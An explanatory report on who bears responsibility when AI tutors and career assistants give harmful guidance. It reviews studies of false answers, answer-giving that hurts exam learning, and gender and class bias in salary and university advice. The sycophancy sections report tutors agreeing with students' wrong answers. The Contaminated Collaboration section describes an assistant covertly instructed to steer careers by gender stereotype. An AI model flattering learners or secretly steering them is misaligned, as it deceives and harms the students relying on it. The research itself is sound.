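# Who Is Responsible When an AI Tutor or Career Assistant Gives Harmful Guidance

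## AI tutors, career assistants and the people behind them

An AI tutor is a program that explains school subjects, sets exercises and comments on a learner's answers in ordinary conversation. A career assistant gives similar conversational help with decisions about education and work, such as which courses to take, where to apply, how to write a CV and what pay to ask for. Most current products of both kinds use a large language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and composes replies to what the user types.

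Responsibility for bad advice is harder to trace when a chatbot generates a new reply each time. During the pandemic, Jon Siapno, a college counsellor in the San Francisco Bay Area, began building a guidance chatbot on an older IBM system. Staff had to write every answer beforehand, and Siapno expected the job to take about two years, according to The Markup's *AI Chatbots Can Cushion the High School Counselor Shortage*. If one of those answers had been wrong, the school could have found whoever wrote it. No person writes a language model's replies. One company trains the model, another may turn it into a product, and a school may hand it out, but usually nobody at any of them has read the reply the learner gets.

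Many learners now get such replies. In OECD countries, 46% of 15-year-old students use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*. A Pew Research Center (2026) survey from autumn 2025 found that 54% of US teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, a figure given in Angelo's *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (2026). In Germany, 92% of people aged 12 to 19 had used AI by mid-2026, and three-quarters of those users had used it for homework or learning, according to EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026). Career advice is a less common use so far. Pearce-Higgins's *AI is already giving careers advice* (2026) cites a UK survey in which nearly a fifth of students and graduates had consulted ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot about careers.

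### Four ways the products reach a learner

The most direct route to AI guidance is a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that the learner opens alone. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that US users send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the school-year peak, and more than 180 million a week in summer. In October 2026 OpenAI added College Planner to ChatGPT for Teens, its version for under-18s. According to Revell's *OpenAI launches college planner in ChatGPT for Teens to track applications* (2026), the planner helps students track application deadlines, financial-aid steps, scholarships and fee waivers. A 17-year-old can get help with both algebra and university applications from one account, without a school being involved.

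Schools and universities also supply general chatbots through their own accounts. California State University (CSU), the largest public university system in the United States, bought ChatGPT Edu for nearly 470,000 students and about 63,000 staff. The Cal State Student Association's *CSU Students' Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026) gives the price as roughly $17 million for 18 months, or about $32 a head. CSU's San José campus dates the next licence to July 2026. For younger pupils, Google's *Utah State brings Gemini for Education to all K-12 schools* announces that its Gemini chatbot will be offered to more than 708,000 students and educators from the 2026-27 school year. These headcounts include everyone given access, and actual use could be much lower.

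Khanmigo, a purpose-built tutor that the nonprofit Khan Academy released in 2023, is instructed to hold back answers and offer hints and questions instead. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports an average of 269,000 interactions each weekday in the 2025-26 school year, but only around 15% of students with access engage with it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years, in which randomly assigned students used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. Of these students, 96% tried the tutor at least once, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, recounts that many students tried to get the answer from Khanmigo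 and largely gave up when it did not give it.

Khanmigo averages about 1.3 million interactions over five weekdays, while ChatGPT receives 460 million schoolwork messages in a peak US week. The comparison is rough, since an interaction may hold many messages and one figure is an average while the other is a peak. But even at twenty messages per interaction, ChatGPT would receive about 17 times as many messages. Any rule that binds only schools and specialist tutoring companies will therefore miss most of the traffic.

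The remaining route is through career assistants run by a school, charity or public employment service. CareerVillage, a Californian nonprofit, offers its Coach free to individuals, and high schools and colleges have begun to build it into their advising. The University of Florida's College of Nursing has a specialised version with local labour-market data, so students can ask what a job pays in a particular county. The Markup reports that Ivy, from the company CollegeVine, has had millions of users on CollegeVine's website and that more than 150 colleges have offered it to their students. Austria's public employment service also runs a career chatbot.

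The boundaries between these products are blurring. Google's *Launch Guide* (2026) describes "study notebooks" in Gemini that quiz a student to find gaps in knowledge and then build a personal sequence of short lessons, which makes them tutors in the ordinary sense. College Planner similarly moves ChatGPT towards career guidance. A company that has designed and advertised a feature for tutoring or career guidance will find it harder to claim that it merely supplies a general tool.

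### Why schools and learners want them

Human advisers are scarce. Almost a quarter of US schools had no counsellor in 2021-22, according to federal data that The Markup cites. California's high schools had 464 students per counsellor around the time ChatGPT appeared, while the American School Counselor Association recommends 250. Both figures are several years old, and staffing may have changed. A counsellor who spent 1,000 hours a year on individual meetings and did nothing else could give each of 464 students about two hours.

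Scarcity also determines who gets those hours. At Making Waves Academy, a charter school in Richmond, California, the heaviest early users of the school's chatbot were 14- to 16-year-olds who could not get appointments because counsellors were focused on students about to graduate. In Britain, Pearce-Higgins describes two-week waits for a careers appointment, and says it is less exposing to tell a chatbot than an adviser that you don't know what to do with your life.

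The reported benefits are help at night and at weekends, no embarrassment, quick work on a CV, and information about jobs that parents know little about. The head of a Californian mentoring charity told The Markup that Coach is far better than nothing for young people in low-income areas who rarely meet anyone with useful connections. Most of this testimony comes from people who make, buy or promote the products. Learners' satisfaction is also weak evidence, because chatbots tend to agree with people. Pearce-Higgins cites research in *Science* in which leading chatbots endorsed users' behaviour 50% more often than humans did.

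The measured evidence for AI tutoring is modest. In the Tennessee trial, students assigned to Khan Academy with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in maths over a school year, about the same as earlier studies found for Khan Academy practice without AI.

Even accurate advice from a chatbot may have a downside. Julia Freeland Fisher of the Clayton Christensen Institute, a research nonprofit, argues that many students make the acquaintances who later help them find work through brief conversations with adults, and that chatbots may displace those conversations. Making Waves decided to retire its chatbot because of this concern.

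### Who can see and change what

Four parties are involved when an AI tutor or career assistant gives guidance. The *model developer* trains the model, and the *product maker* turns it into a tutor or career assistant. The *deployer*, which is a school, university, employment service or employer, provides the product to people, and the *learner* receives the guidance. One organisation may hold several of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and product maker of ChatGPT for Teens, which normally has no deployer because OpenAI intends it for learning outside the classroom. Khanmigo involves all four parties. Khan Academy built recent features with Google's Gemini models, according to Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice*, and school districts provide Khanmigo to pupils.

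| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results; conversations on its own products, within its privacy terms | Training; the model's general safety behaviour; age settings on its own products |
| Product maker | Logs of conversations with its product | Instructions to the model; source material; permitted topics; when the tutor steps in |
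| Deployer | Accounts and usage totals; in some products, pupils' progress | Whether the product is on, and for which ages; how staff supervise it |
| Learner | Their own conversation | What to ask; whether to check; the final decision |

A company that builds a tutor on someone else's model still has considerable influence over how the tutor behaves. Khan, in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, writes that AI is poor at creating material that meets school standards on the spot and works better with exercises written by people. Khan Academy therefore supplies the exercises. It also decides when the tutor offers help. In the redesigned Khanmigo, a student who asks for help before trying a problem gets little more than a hint, while one who answers incorrectly is offered the chance to work through the problem with the tutor. Khan Academy reports that its staff study transcripts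 of student chats and that they ran a series of tests on changes to the tutor between October 2025 and April 2026. A company that reads transcripts can hardly claim not to know about an error that recurs in them.

Deployers have cruder controls, mostly on/off switches. Google (2026) opened Gemini in Google Classroom, its software for managing coursework, to students of all ages from 10 August 2026. The Gemini tab is on by default, but students can use its features only if an administrator has also enabled Gemini or its companion notebook tool. If a school had already turned the tab off for students, it stays off. An administrator can exclude under-18s by putting them in a separate group and disabling the tab for that group. So a school that leaves these settings unchanged is still making a choice about children's access, even if nobody there has considered it.

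Deployers rarely see the advice itself. According to Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Frequently Asked Questions*, the university's administrators see basic account information and totals, such as the number of active users per day, but do not review individual prompts or replies, apart from rare exceptions. This protects students' privacy, but if the chatbot told forty students the wrong prerequisite for a nursing degree, the university's routine data would show only forty active users. Privacy also limits what developers see. Google promises Utah's schools that it will not train its models on their conversations, so errors in those conversations do not reach Google through training data.

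The learner decides whether to act on an AI's answer but knows the least about how it was produced. Few learners have had much preparation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI finds gap between students' AI use and school guidance* (2026) reports research in which 79% of students had used AI for homework and 47% had been shown how to use it, though OpenAI, which published the figures, gave no sample size. Dartmouth (2026) surveyed 1,003 US college students, many of whom said they were mostly self-taught in AI.

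### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these three words interchangeably, but they can refer to different parties in the same case. Suppose a college puts a career assistant on its website, and the assistant tells a student that a $2,000 scholarship closes on 31 March. It closed on 1 March, and the student misses it. An engineer at the company that made the assistant knew that the list of dates was a year old and released the assistant anyway.

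The engineer knew and could have acted, so they are *morally responsible* and deserve blame. *Accountability* is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) breaks accountability into three powers of a "forum" (whoever does the judging), which are to request information, to discuss it, and to sanction. The college's president is accountable to the trustees, who can demand an explanation, dispute it and dismiss the president. The engineer may be accountable to nobody outside the company. Kun considers the sanction essential, so on this view a company that publishes a frank explanation of its error but faces no consequence has not been held to account.

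*Liability* is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or bear another legal penalty. In this case, it would determine whether anyone owes the student $2,000, and it's possible that no one does, even if someone is clearly to blame. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if it took every reasonable care. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, notes in Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* that an AI system cannot itself be liable and that a person or legal entity behind it must be. It is still unclear which person or entity that is, partly because most AI injury disputes settle before a judge decides them.

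### Four kinds of harmful guidance

In this report, guidance counts as harmful when it is false, skewed or badly taught and leaves the learner worse off. The simplest case is a *false fact*, such as a wrong deadline, entry requirement or chemical formula. Someone can check it against a reliable source, and a student who saved the conversation has a record of the mistake.

*Steering* means guiding otherwise identical people towards different choices because of gender, nationality, class or a similar trait. A chatbot might suggest nursing to a girl and medicine to a boy with the same grades. Each suggestion looks sensible on its own, so the learner has no reason to complain. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many matched conversations, as researchers have done for salary and university advice.

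Other harm comes from *teaching that leaves the learner less able*, even when every answer is correct. A student who has a chatbot solve each equation can hand in perfect homework and then be unable to solve one in the exam. The OECD found that students who use AI for specific schoolwork tasks, such as summarising or drafting, score about 20 points lower in science than students who do not, a gap of about a year of schooling. Students who use AI weekly for general purposes score about the same as non-users. These are correlations, and weaker students may simply use AI more often.

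Finally, there is *advice that endangers safety*, such as instructions for a home chemistry experiment that omit the need for ventilation. General chatbots carry a further risk because students use them for both homework and private troubles. In the Pew survey, 12% of US teenagers said they had got emotional support from a chatbot. Freeland Fisher considers AI companions, which young people use for friendship or romance, far more dangerous than college and career advisers. CareerVillage has nonetheless restricted Coach to career development, and Coach declines long conversations about anything else.

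## How AI tutors mislead students

A student working on 3x + 5 = 20 types "Is x = 2?" The tutor's reply can go wrong in four ways. It may misjudge what the student knows and explain negative numbers to someone who has only mixed up two steps. It may state something false, such as x = 6. It may agree that x = 2 because the student sounds sure. Or it may reply that x = 5 and show the working, which is correct but leaves the student nothing to do. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to argue that a clear, accurate answer can still be bad tutoring.

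### Misjudging what the student knows

A tutor that adapts to a student needs a running estimate of what the student has mastered. Older tutoring software often keeps one through *knowledge tracing*, in which a small statistical model updates the probability that the student has mastered each skill after every answer. A language model has no such record unless the product maker adds one, so it can only estimate what the student knows from the text it is given.

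In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can predict from a student's past answers whether the next one will be right. They used about 450,000 answers by 8,000 students on ASSISTments, an online maths platform. They compared deep knowledge tracing, a small neural network that learns from such answer records, with Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, which they tested both as released and after extra training on the same records.

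The main measure was AUC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Knowledge tracing scored 0.83, Llama as released 0.69, and Llama with extra training 0.77. The released model was far too optimistic, predicting only 20% of students' mistakes, compared with 64% for knowledge tracing. Its estimates of a student's mastery also moved in the wrong direction about half the time, for example falling after a correct answer. Knowledge tracing also made this error often, 41% of the time.

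This test was narrow. Llama 3 8B is much smaller than the models behind current products, and it received only question numbers, skill names and marks, whereas a live tutor can read the student's working. But Hooshyar and colleagues also describe an experiment by Borchers and Shou that gave three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, much richer context from 75 real tutoring situations. Borchers and Shou removed one piece of information at a time, such as a hint or the student's wrong steps, and found that only removing the wrong steps changed the replies.

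The product maker is best placed to prevent this failure, and doing so takes little computing time. The knowledge-tracing model trained in 51 seconds on modest hardware, while the extra training for Llama took 198 hours on two high-end processors. Before buying a product, a school can ask whether it keeps a record of what each student knows. Students can say that they are stuck, but they often can't identify what they are stuck on.

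### Stating something false

The best-known measurement of false answers in tutoring is now old. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 with tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes a separate accuracy check. The researchers sent the plainer of their two tutors the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems. The tutor was right 51% of the time, and most of its errors were in reasoning rather than arithmetic.

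Newer models do much better, though the available figures measure different things. In the *SafeTutors* tests, GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, gave false or misleading content in 4% to 12% of single replies, depending on the subject. In a British school trial of LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, human tutors approved 76.4% of its draft replies with little or no editing, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. The tutors may have changed the others for tone or teaching style as well as for errors. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) let students dispute AI tutors' answers to practice problems the AI tutors had written. Students disputed about 11% of the maths answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any model, but nobody checked whether the students were right.

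Product makers can prevent most of these errors in exercises they set. For their second tutor, Bastani and colleagues put the teachers' correct solution into the model's instructions. That doesn't work when a student pastes in homework the product maker has never seen, so accuracy there depends mainly on the model developer. Students can't be relied on to catch the errors. They should have found the tutor's arithmetic mistakes easier to catch than its faulty reasoning, but in the Turkish school both lowered practice scores by about the same amount, probably because many students were copying.

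### Agreeing with a wrong answer

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic model may fail to challenge a student's wrong answer even if it solves the same problem correctly when asked directly. Training is a likely cause, because developers adjust models towards replies that people rate highly, and people often prefer agreement to correction.

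*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a test of whether AI models give way when students defend wrong ideas. In each short dialogue, a simulated student defends one of 360 common misconceptions from six subjects. The student may claim authority ("my notes say I'm right"), appeal to feelings ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"), or use advanced jargon that doesn't fit the lesson, such as the language of relativity in a question about basic mechanics. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 resisted jargon fairly well but gave way more often to authority and feelings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was substantially vulnerable to jargon. The test covered only two models, too few to show how common the problem is across AI tutors.

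Some deference can be reasonable, since a teacher may use unusual notation that the tutor should follow, and blunt correction can make a student give up. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this, and count a failure only when the tutor endorses or blurs a misconception after the student has pushed for agreement. That definition seems right but is hard to apply, because gently correcting a student and politely giving in can look very similar. They therefore report how often their two automated judges disagreed.

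Sycophancy probably hurts weaker students most, because they are wrong more often and a tutor that agrees with them confirms their misconceptions. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) raises this concern about feedback that depends on the student's earlier answers.

The model developer has the most control over a tutor's tendency to agree with students who are wrong, since that tendency comes largely from training. OpenAI used this control in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. Product makers can make the problem worse through the instructions they give a tutor. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices fixing errors in machine-learning code, made a tutor highly sycophantic through written instructions, including one never to correct the user. A product maker who tells a tutor to be "always supportive" may get a milder form of sycophancy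 by accident. To avoid inviting agreement, a student can ask "what is x?" instead of "x is 2, right?", but a student confident of a wrong answer has little reason to.

### What happens in longer conversations

Hazra and colleagues tested all of these failures together in *SafeTutors*, which sorts tutoring harms into 11 categories and 48 narrower risks. For example, the "informational" category covers false or misleading content, and the "cognitive" category covers replies that let the student avoid thinking. The "pedagogical relationship" category covers excessive trust in the tutor, dependence on it and emotional attachment.

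The test has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations in maths, physics and chemistry. In each conversation, a simulated student pushes the tutor towards a particular failure over five to eight turns. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini and ten models that anyone can download, with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three AI judges voted on whether each response was harmful.

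Informational harm fell from 60.5% of single replies to 11.9% of longer conversations, but average harm across all categories rose by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in maths. The paper's headline figure, a rise in "pedagogical failures" from 17.7% to 77.8%, covers only the relationship category. The contrast is clearest in GPT-5-mini, which gave false or misleading content in at most 6% of longer conversations in any subject. In those conversations it failed in the relationship category 88% to 93% of the time and in the cognitive category 82% to 93%.

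These rates overstate what an ordinary student would encounter, because the researchers wrote the questions to provoke failures and used an automated filter to discard those that seemed too innocent. The short and long sets also contain different questions, which may explain part of the change. The ten downloadable models are from 2023 and 2024. The paper's claim that every model exceeded 60% harm in at least five categories for single questions conflicts with its results for GPT-5-mini, which exceeded that level in only three.

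A school that tests a tutor with a dozen separate questions could find the answers accurate and miss how the tutor behaves after a student has pressured it for ten minutes. The product maker has much less excuse for missing this, because it can run long test conversations before release and read real ones afterwards.

### Handing over the solution

Bastani and colleagues' main experiment shows how successful practice can hide a failure to learn. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems, then sat an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades.

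The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups. The first had only notes and textbooks during practice. The second also had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT and had brief instructions to act as a tutor. The third had GPT Tutor, whose instructions included the correct solution, common mistakes and how to respond to them, and an order to give hints without revealing the full answer. These are the average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' previous grades:

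| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor, which added safeguards, raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores.

GPT Base was wrong half the time, but its errors don't clearly explain the loss. The researchers compared each practice problem with its partner in the exam and found no clear sign that students did worse on exam problems whose practice partners GPT Base often got wrong. Students' messages suggest a different explanation, because those with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor increasingly attempted the problem or asked for help. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two safeguards, since GPT Tutor had both the correct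 solutions and instructions to withhold them.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a much larger study by Sina Rismanchian and colleagues, suggests that something similar has happened outside experiments. It analyses millions of records from ALEKS, a maths platform, and compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are awkward to enter. By late 2025, high school students were spending 31% less time on word problems than before ChatGPT, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*. Their time on graphing problems had barely changed. Among college students who practised on ALEKS and then retook a supervised placement test, the share of word problems answered correctly fell from about 80% to 60%, with no decline in graphing. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone used AI, but a general decline in maths skills should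 have affected both kinds of problem.

### Why other trials find that AI helps

Several newer trials report learning gains from AI tutors. *StudentBench* tested 2,383 participants in summer 2026, mostly aged 18 to 23, with questions modelled on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. After an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, students improved by 6 percentage points more than a control group, or about one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Expert human tutors achieved about the same. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that British GCSE science students assigned to an AI tutor called Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual. Almost a third of the students dropped out before that test, more of them from the control group, so the result is less reliable than it looks. *On-Premises Multi-Course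 RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes an earlier trial in undergraduate physics, which found that a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes.

What students do with an AI's help seems to matter more to their learning than how strong the model is. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies using ChatGPT-3.5 and those using the stronger ChatGPT-4.

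*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a benefit because it tested ordinary ChatGPT with no tutoring safeguards. In the study, 211 US undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, which suggests a lasting benefit but could be due to chance.

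Chat logs showed that 61% of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work. Most of the rest did both. Students who had AI do the work handed in much better essays than students without AI, but that advantage had vanished when everyone wrote another essay unaided a week later. Students who worked with AI still had higher test scores. Students chose how to use AI, so the groups may have differed to begin with, and the group that had AI do the work was very small. But Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments in which researchers steered students towards using AI as a tutor, and this raised later test scores in four of them.

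Time is the other part of the explanation. Everyone in this experiment studied for roughly the same time, so students who wrote less could read more. But a student doing homework can stop after getting the answer in ten seconds. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on it as their classmates scored just as well as those who didn't use AI. The ALEKS results fit this pattern.

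The size of a gain also depends on what the control group does. In *StudentBench*, the control group watched unrelated videos, so some of the benefit may have come from practising GRE questions. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. In March 2026 they gave more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee the same maths platform, with videos, exercises and worked solutions, and added an AI tutor for a random half. They also required a random half to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

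The AI tutor slowed students down but helped them recover from mistakes in fewer attempts. A week later, among students under the three-in-a-row rule, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of problem they had practised, a result of borderline statistical significance. The rule alone raised the share of students who reached three correct answers in a row by 29 percentage points but had no detectable effect on their scores a week later. The number of students a product maker advertises as having "mastered" a skill on its platform may therefore be a poor measure of how much they retain.

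The product maker can prevent much of the harm from answer-giving, at little cost, by changing the tutor's instructions and the exercises around it. But a student who wants the answer can open ChatGPT in another tab, where neither the maker nor the school controls the settings. Schools can still decide whether practice counts towards grades and how much of it is supervised. Students may not notice that they are learning less, so a supervised test may be the first sign of it. In the Turkish experiment, students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

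## How career and university advice becomes skewed

A student can check a maths tutor's answer by solving the equation, but there is no similar way to check whether a manager should ask for a salary of $150,000 or $156,000, or whether a student should apply to Leeds or Toronto. Because several answers are defensible, a career assistant can give two similar people different advice without telling either of them anything false.

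### How a name changes the answer

Suppose two marketing managers with identical CVs ask a chatbot to help them negotiate a job offer, and one signs the message Claire and the other Daniel. The chatbot suggests that Claire ask first for flexible hours and that Daniel ask first for stock options, although neither mentioned children or money. Language models learn in training to associate names and pronouns with particular jobs, family roles and levels of pay. The advice is therefore based on a guess from the name, but it looks like helpful tailoring.

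A user's name or background can affect an assistant's later advice even if the user mentioned it only once, in an unrelated chat. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* that few people would state their sex, ethnicity and migration history in a single query, but that an assistant with a memory has probably collected these details already.

Researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, what opening salary a specialist in Denver should request, and varied how the user described themselves. Newer models have since replaced all four. In 111 of 400 comparisons, such as woman against man or refugee against expatriate, the recommendations differed by more than chance would readily explain. When the models answered exam questions in the role of people from these groups, only 2 of 720 comparisons showed a reliable difference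 in accuracy. A developer that tested for bias only with exam questions would have missed nearly all of the bias in the salary advice.

Most developers don't release the intermediate versions of their models, so it is hard to tell which stage of training produces these associations. The Allen Institute for AI does release them for OLMo 3. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of a small OLMo 3 model write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The later rounds of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, together roughly tripled the odds that the model would write about a woman, but the original model's stereotypes about which jobs are women's work persisted. The study tested stories rather than advice, and only one small model, but the result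 suggests that a developer can't assume its general training has dealt with stereotypes in career guidance.

### Salary and negotiation advice

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on recent models. It reports two audit studies totaling 86,000 queries. In an audit study, researchers send a system many matched queries that differ in one trait and compare the answers.

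The first study sent 6,000 open-ended requests, modelled on what professionals had typed into a negotiation-coaching tool. The fictional candidates were 35 or 45 years old, worked as marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants, and stated their gender. The recommended salaries were on average $2,408 higher for men. Common terms, such as health and retirement benefits, came up about equally often for both sexes, but less common terms differed by gender. Women received 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave, while men received 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options.

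For the second study, Born and her co-authors registered their predictions in advance and sent 20,000 queries each to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This time only a first name and matching pronouns signalled gender. Each model recommended a target salary and a range, then ranked 25 employment terms by priority.

All four models (Llama, Claude, GPT and Gemini) recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama, $15,915 for Claude, and $5,820 for the four models pooled. The researchers warn against relying on the pooled figure because it depends on how much weight each model gets. Each model answered the same number of queries, so the pooled gap is roughly a simple average. Claude therefore accounts for about two-thirds of it, and the gaps for GPT and Gemini must average around $2,900. Anyone assessing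 a particular career assistant needs the gap for the model it uses.

The models also gave men negotiating ranges that were $2,961 wider on average. Born and colleagues read this as encouragement to negotiate more flexibly, but a wider range isn't clearly an advantage, since it can also mean accepting less.

The models also ranked employment terms differently for women and men. In the table, a figure above 1 means the models tended to give the term higher priority for women, and a figure below 1 means higher priority for men.

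| Employment term | Odds ratio, women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

Of the 25 terms, the models favoured 10 for women and 14 for men, with no significant difference for wellness programmes. To test whether this pattern followed social stereotypes, the researchers asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The terms people linked to caregiving were mostly those the models ranked higher for women. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match, so random variation between terms is a poor explanation.

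Nobody in these studies acted on the advice, and Born and colleagues say that effects on real careers remain unproven. The losses could be large because raises usually build on starting pay. If the whole salary gap carried through to a job offer and pay then rose 3% a year, a woman would lose about $18,000 over ten years with Llama's gap and about $182,000 with Claude's. Real losses would probably be smaller, since employers don't always pay what candidates ask for. The studies also covered only US jobs, English prompts and stereotypically white names, and the companies may have changed their models since.

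In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) audited four versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o advised job candidates who used "he" to ask for salaries $809 higher on average than those who used "she". The differences between versions were much larger. At the time, users who ran out of free messages dropped to an older version that recommended substantially less, which could lower the recommended salary by more than the difference between pronouns.

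### Job suggestions and career plans

The evidence that current chatbots suggest different jobs to men and women is weaker. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 three times to suggest an ideal job for each of 24 fictional Italian graduates. They found no significant gender difference in the jobs or industries it suggested. But with only 36 answers for each gender, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. For example, GPT-5 suggested human resources roles to women five times and to men once, which could be chance or a real tendency.

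The adjectives GPT-5 used to describe the candidates did differ significantly between women and men. It used words such as "empathetic" and "supportive" 27 times for women and 11 times for men, and words such as "influential" and "ambitious" 13 times for women and 25 times for men. This matters because people also use career assistants to write CVs and cover letters. A woman could get the same job suggestion as a man but apply with a weaker description of herself.

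In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant's bias ends up in what people write. They asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a fictional graduate whose biography varied only in name and pronouns. One group wrote without AI. The other two used Llama 3.3 70B, instructed either to judge the graduate by experience and skills alone or to favour gender-stereotyped careers without disclosing it.

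With the biased assistant, 71% of plans recommended a job in which the graduate's own sex makes up more than 60% of US workers, compared with 45% without AI and 39% with the neutral assistant. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. The change was greatest in plans for women, 70% of which recommended a female-dominated job with the biased assistant, compared with 15% with the neutral one. When asked afterwards, no student who had used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual.

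Hossain and colleagues created the bias deliberately, so these percentages don't measure how often real products steer people. Students were also planning someone else's career, and may be more careful with their own. But the experiment shows how much control a product maker has, because both groups with AI used the same model and only its written instructions differed.

### University recommendations

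In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) created 360 student profiles by combining 40 nationalities, three genders and three levels of family wealth. Each simulated student asked for three universities with suitable master's programmes and "a good chance of acceptance". Three small models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, each answered every request ten times.

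Depending on the model, 52% to 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom. These countries have about 19% of the universities in the QS world ranking, which the researchers used as their catalogue. They have a larger share of the top places, so it is unsurprising that the models favoured them somewhat, but the neglect of other countries is hard to defend. When asked the basic question, Llama recommended only one of India's 46 ranked universities, and the other two models recommended none. The question's wording may partly explain this, because a student who volunteers their nationality sounds as if they want to study abroad.

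The advice also varied with students' social class. On a scale where 1 is the top of the ranking, Mistral's recommendations averaged 0.96 for students who described their background as high-class and 0.57 for those who said low-class. The models also suggested engineering more often to men and social policy more often to women and transgender students, many of whom got social-policy suggestions even after describing a strong engineering record.

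Shailya and colleagues also scored how accessible each recommended university was to the student:

Accessibility = e^(−λd)

Here *d* is the distance in kilometres between the capitals of the student's country and the university's country, and λ determines how quickly accessibility falls with distance. The paper sets λ at 0.0001 for wealthy students, 0.0005 for the middle group and 0.001 for poor students. New Delhi is about 6,700 km from London, so for a wealthy Indian student λd is 0.67 and a British university scores e^(−0.67), or 0.51. The same university scores 0.035 for a middle-income student and 0.001 for a poor student, which makes it almost inaccessible to the poor student.

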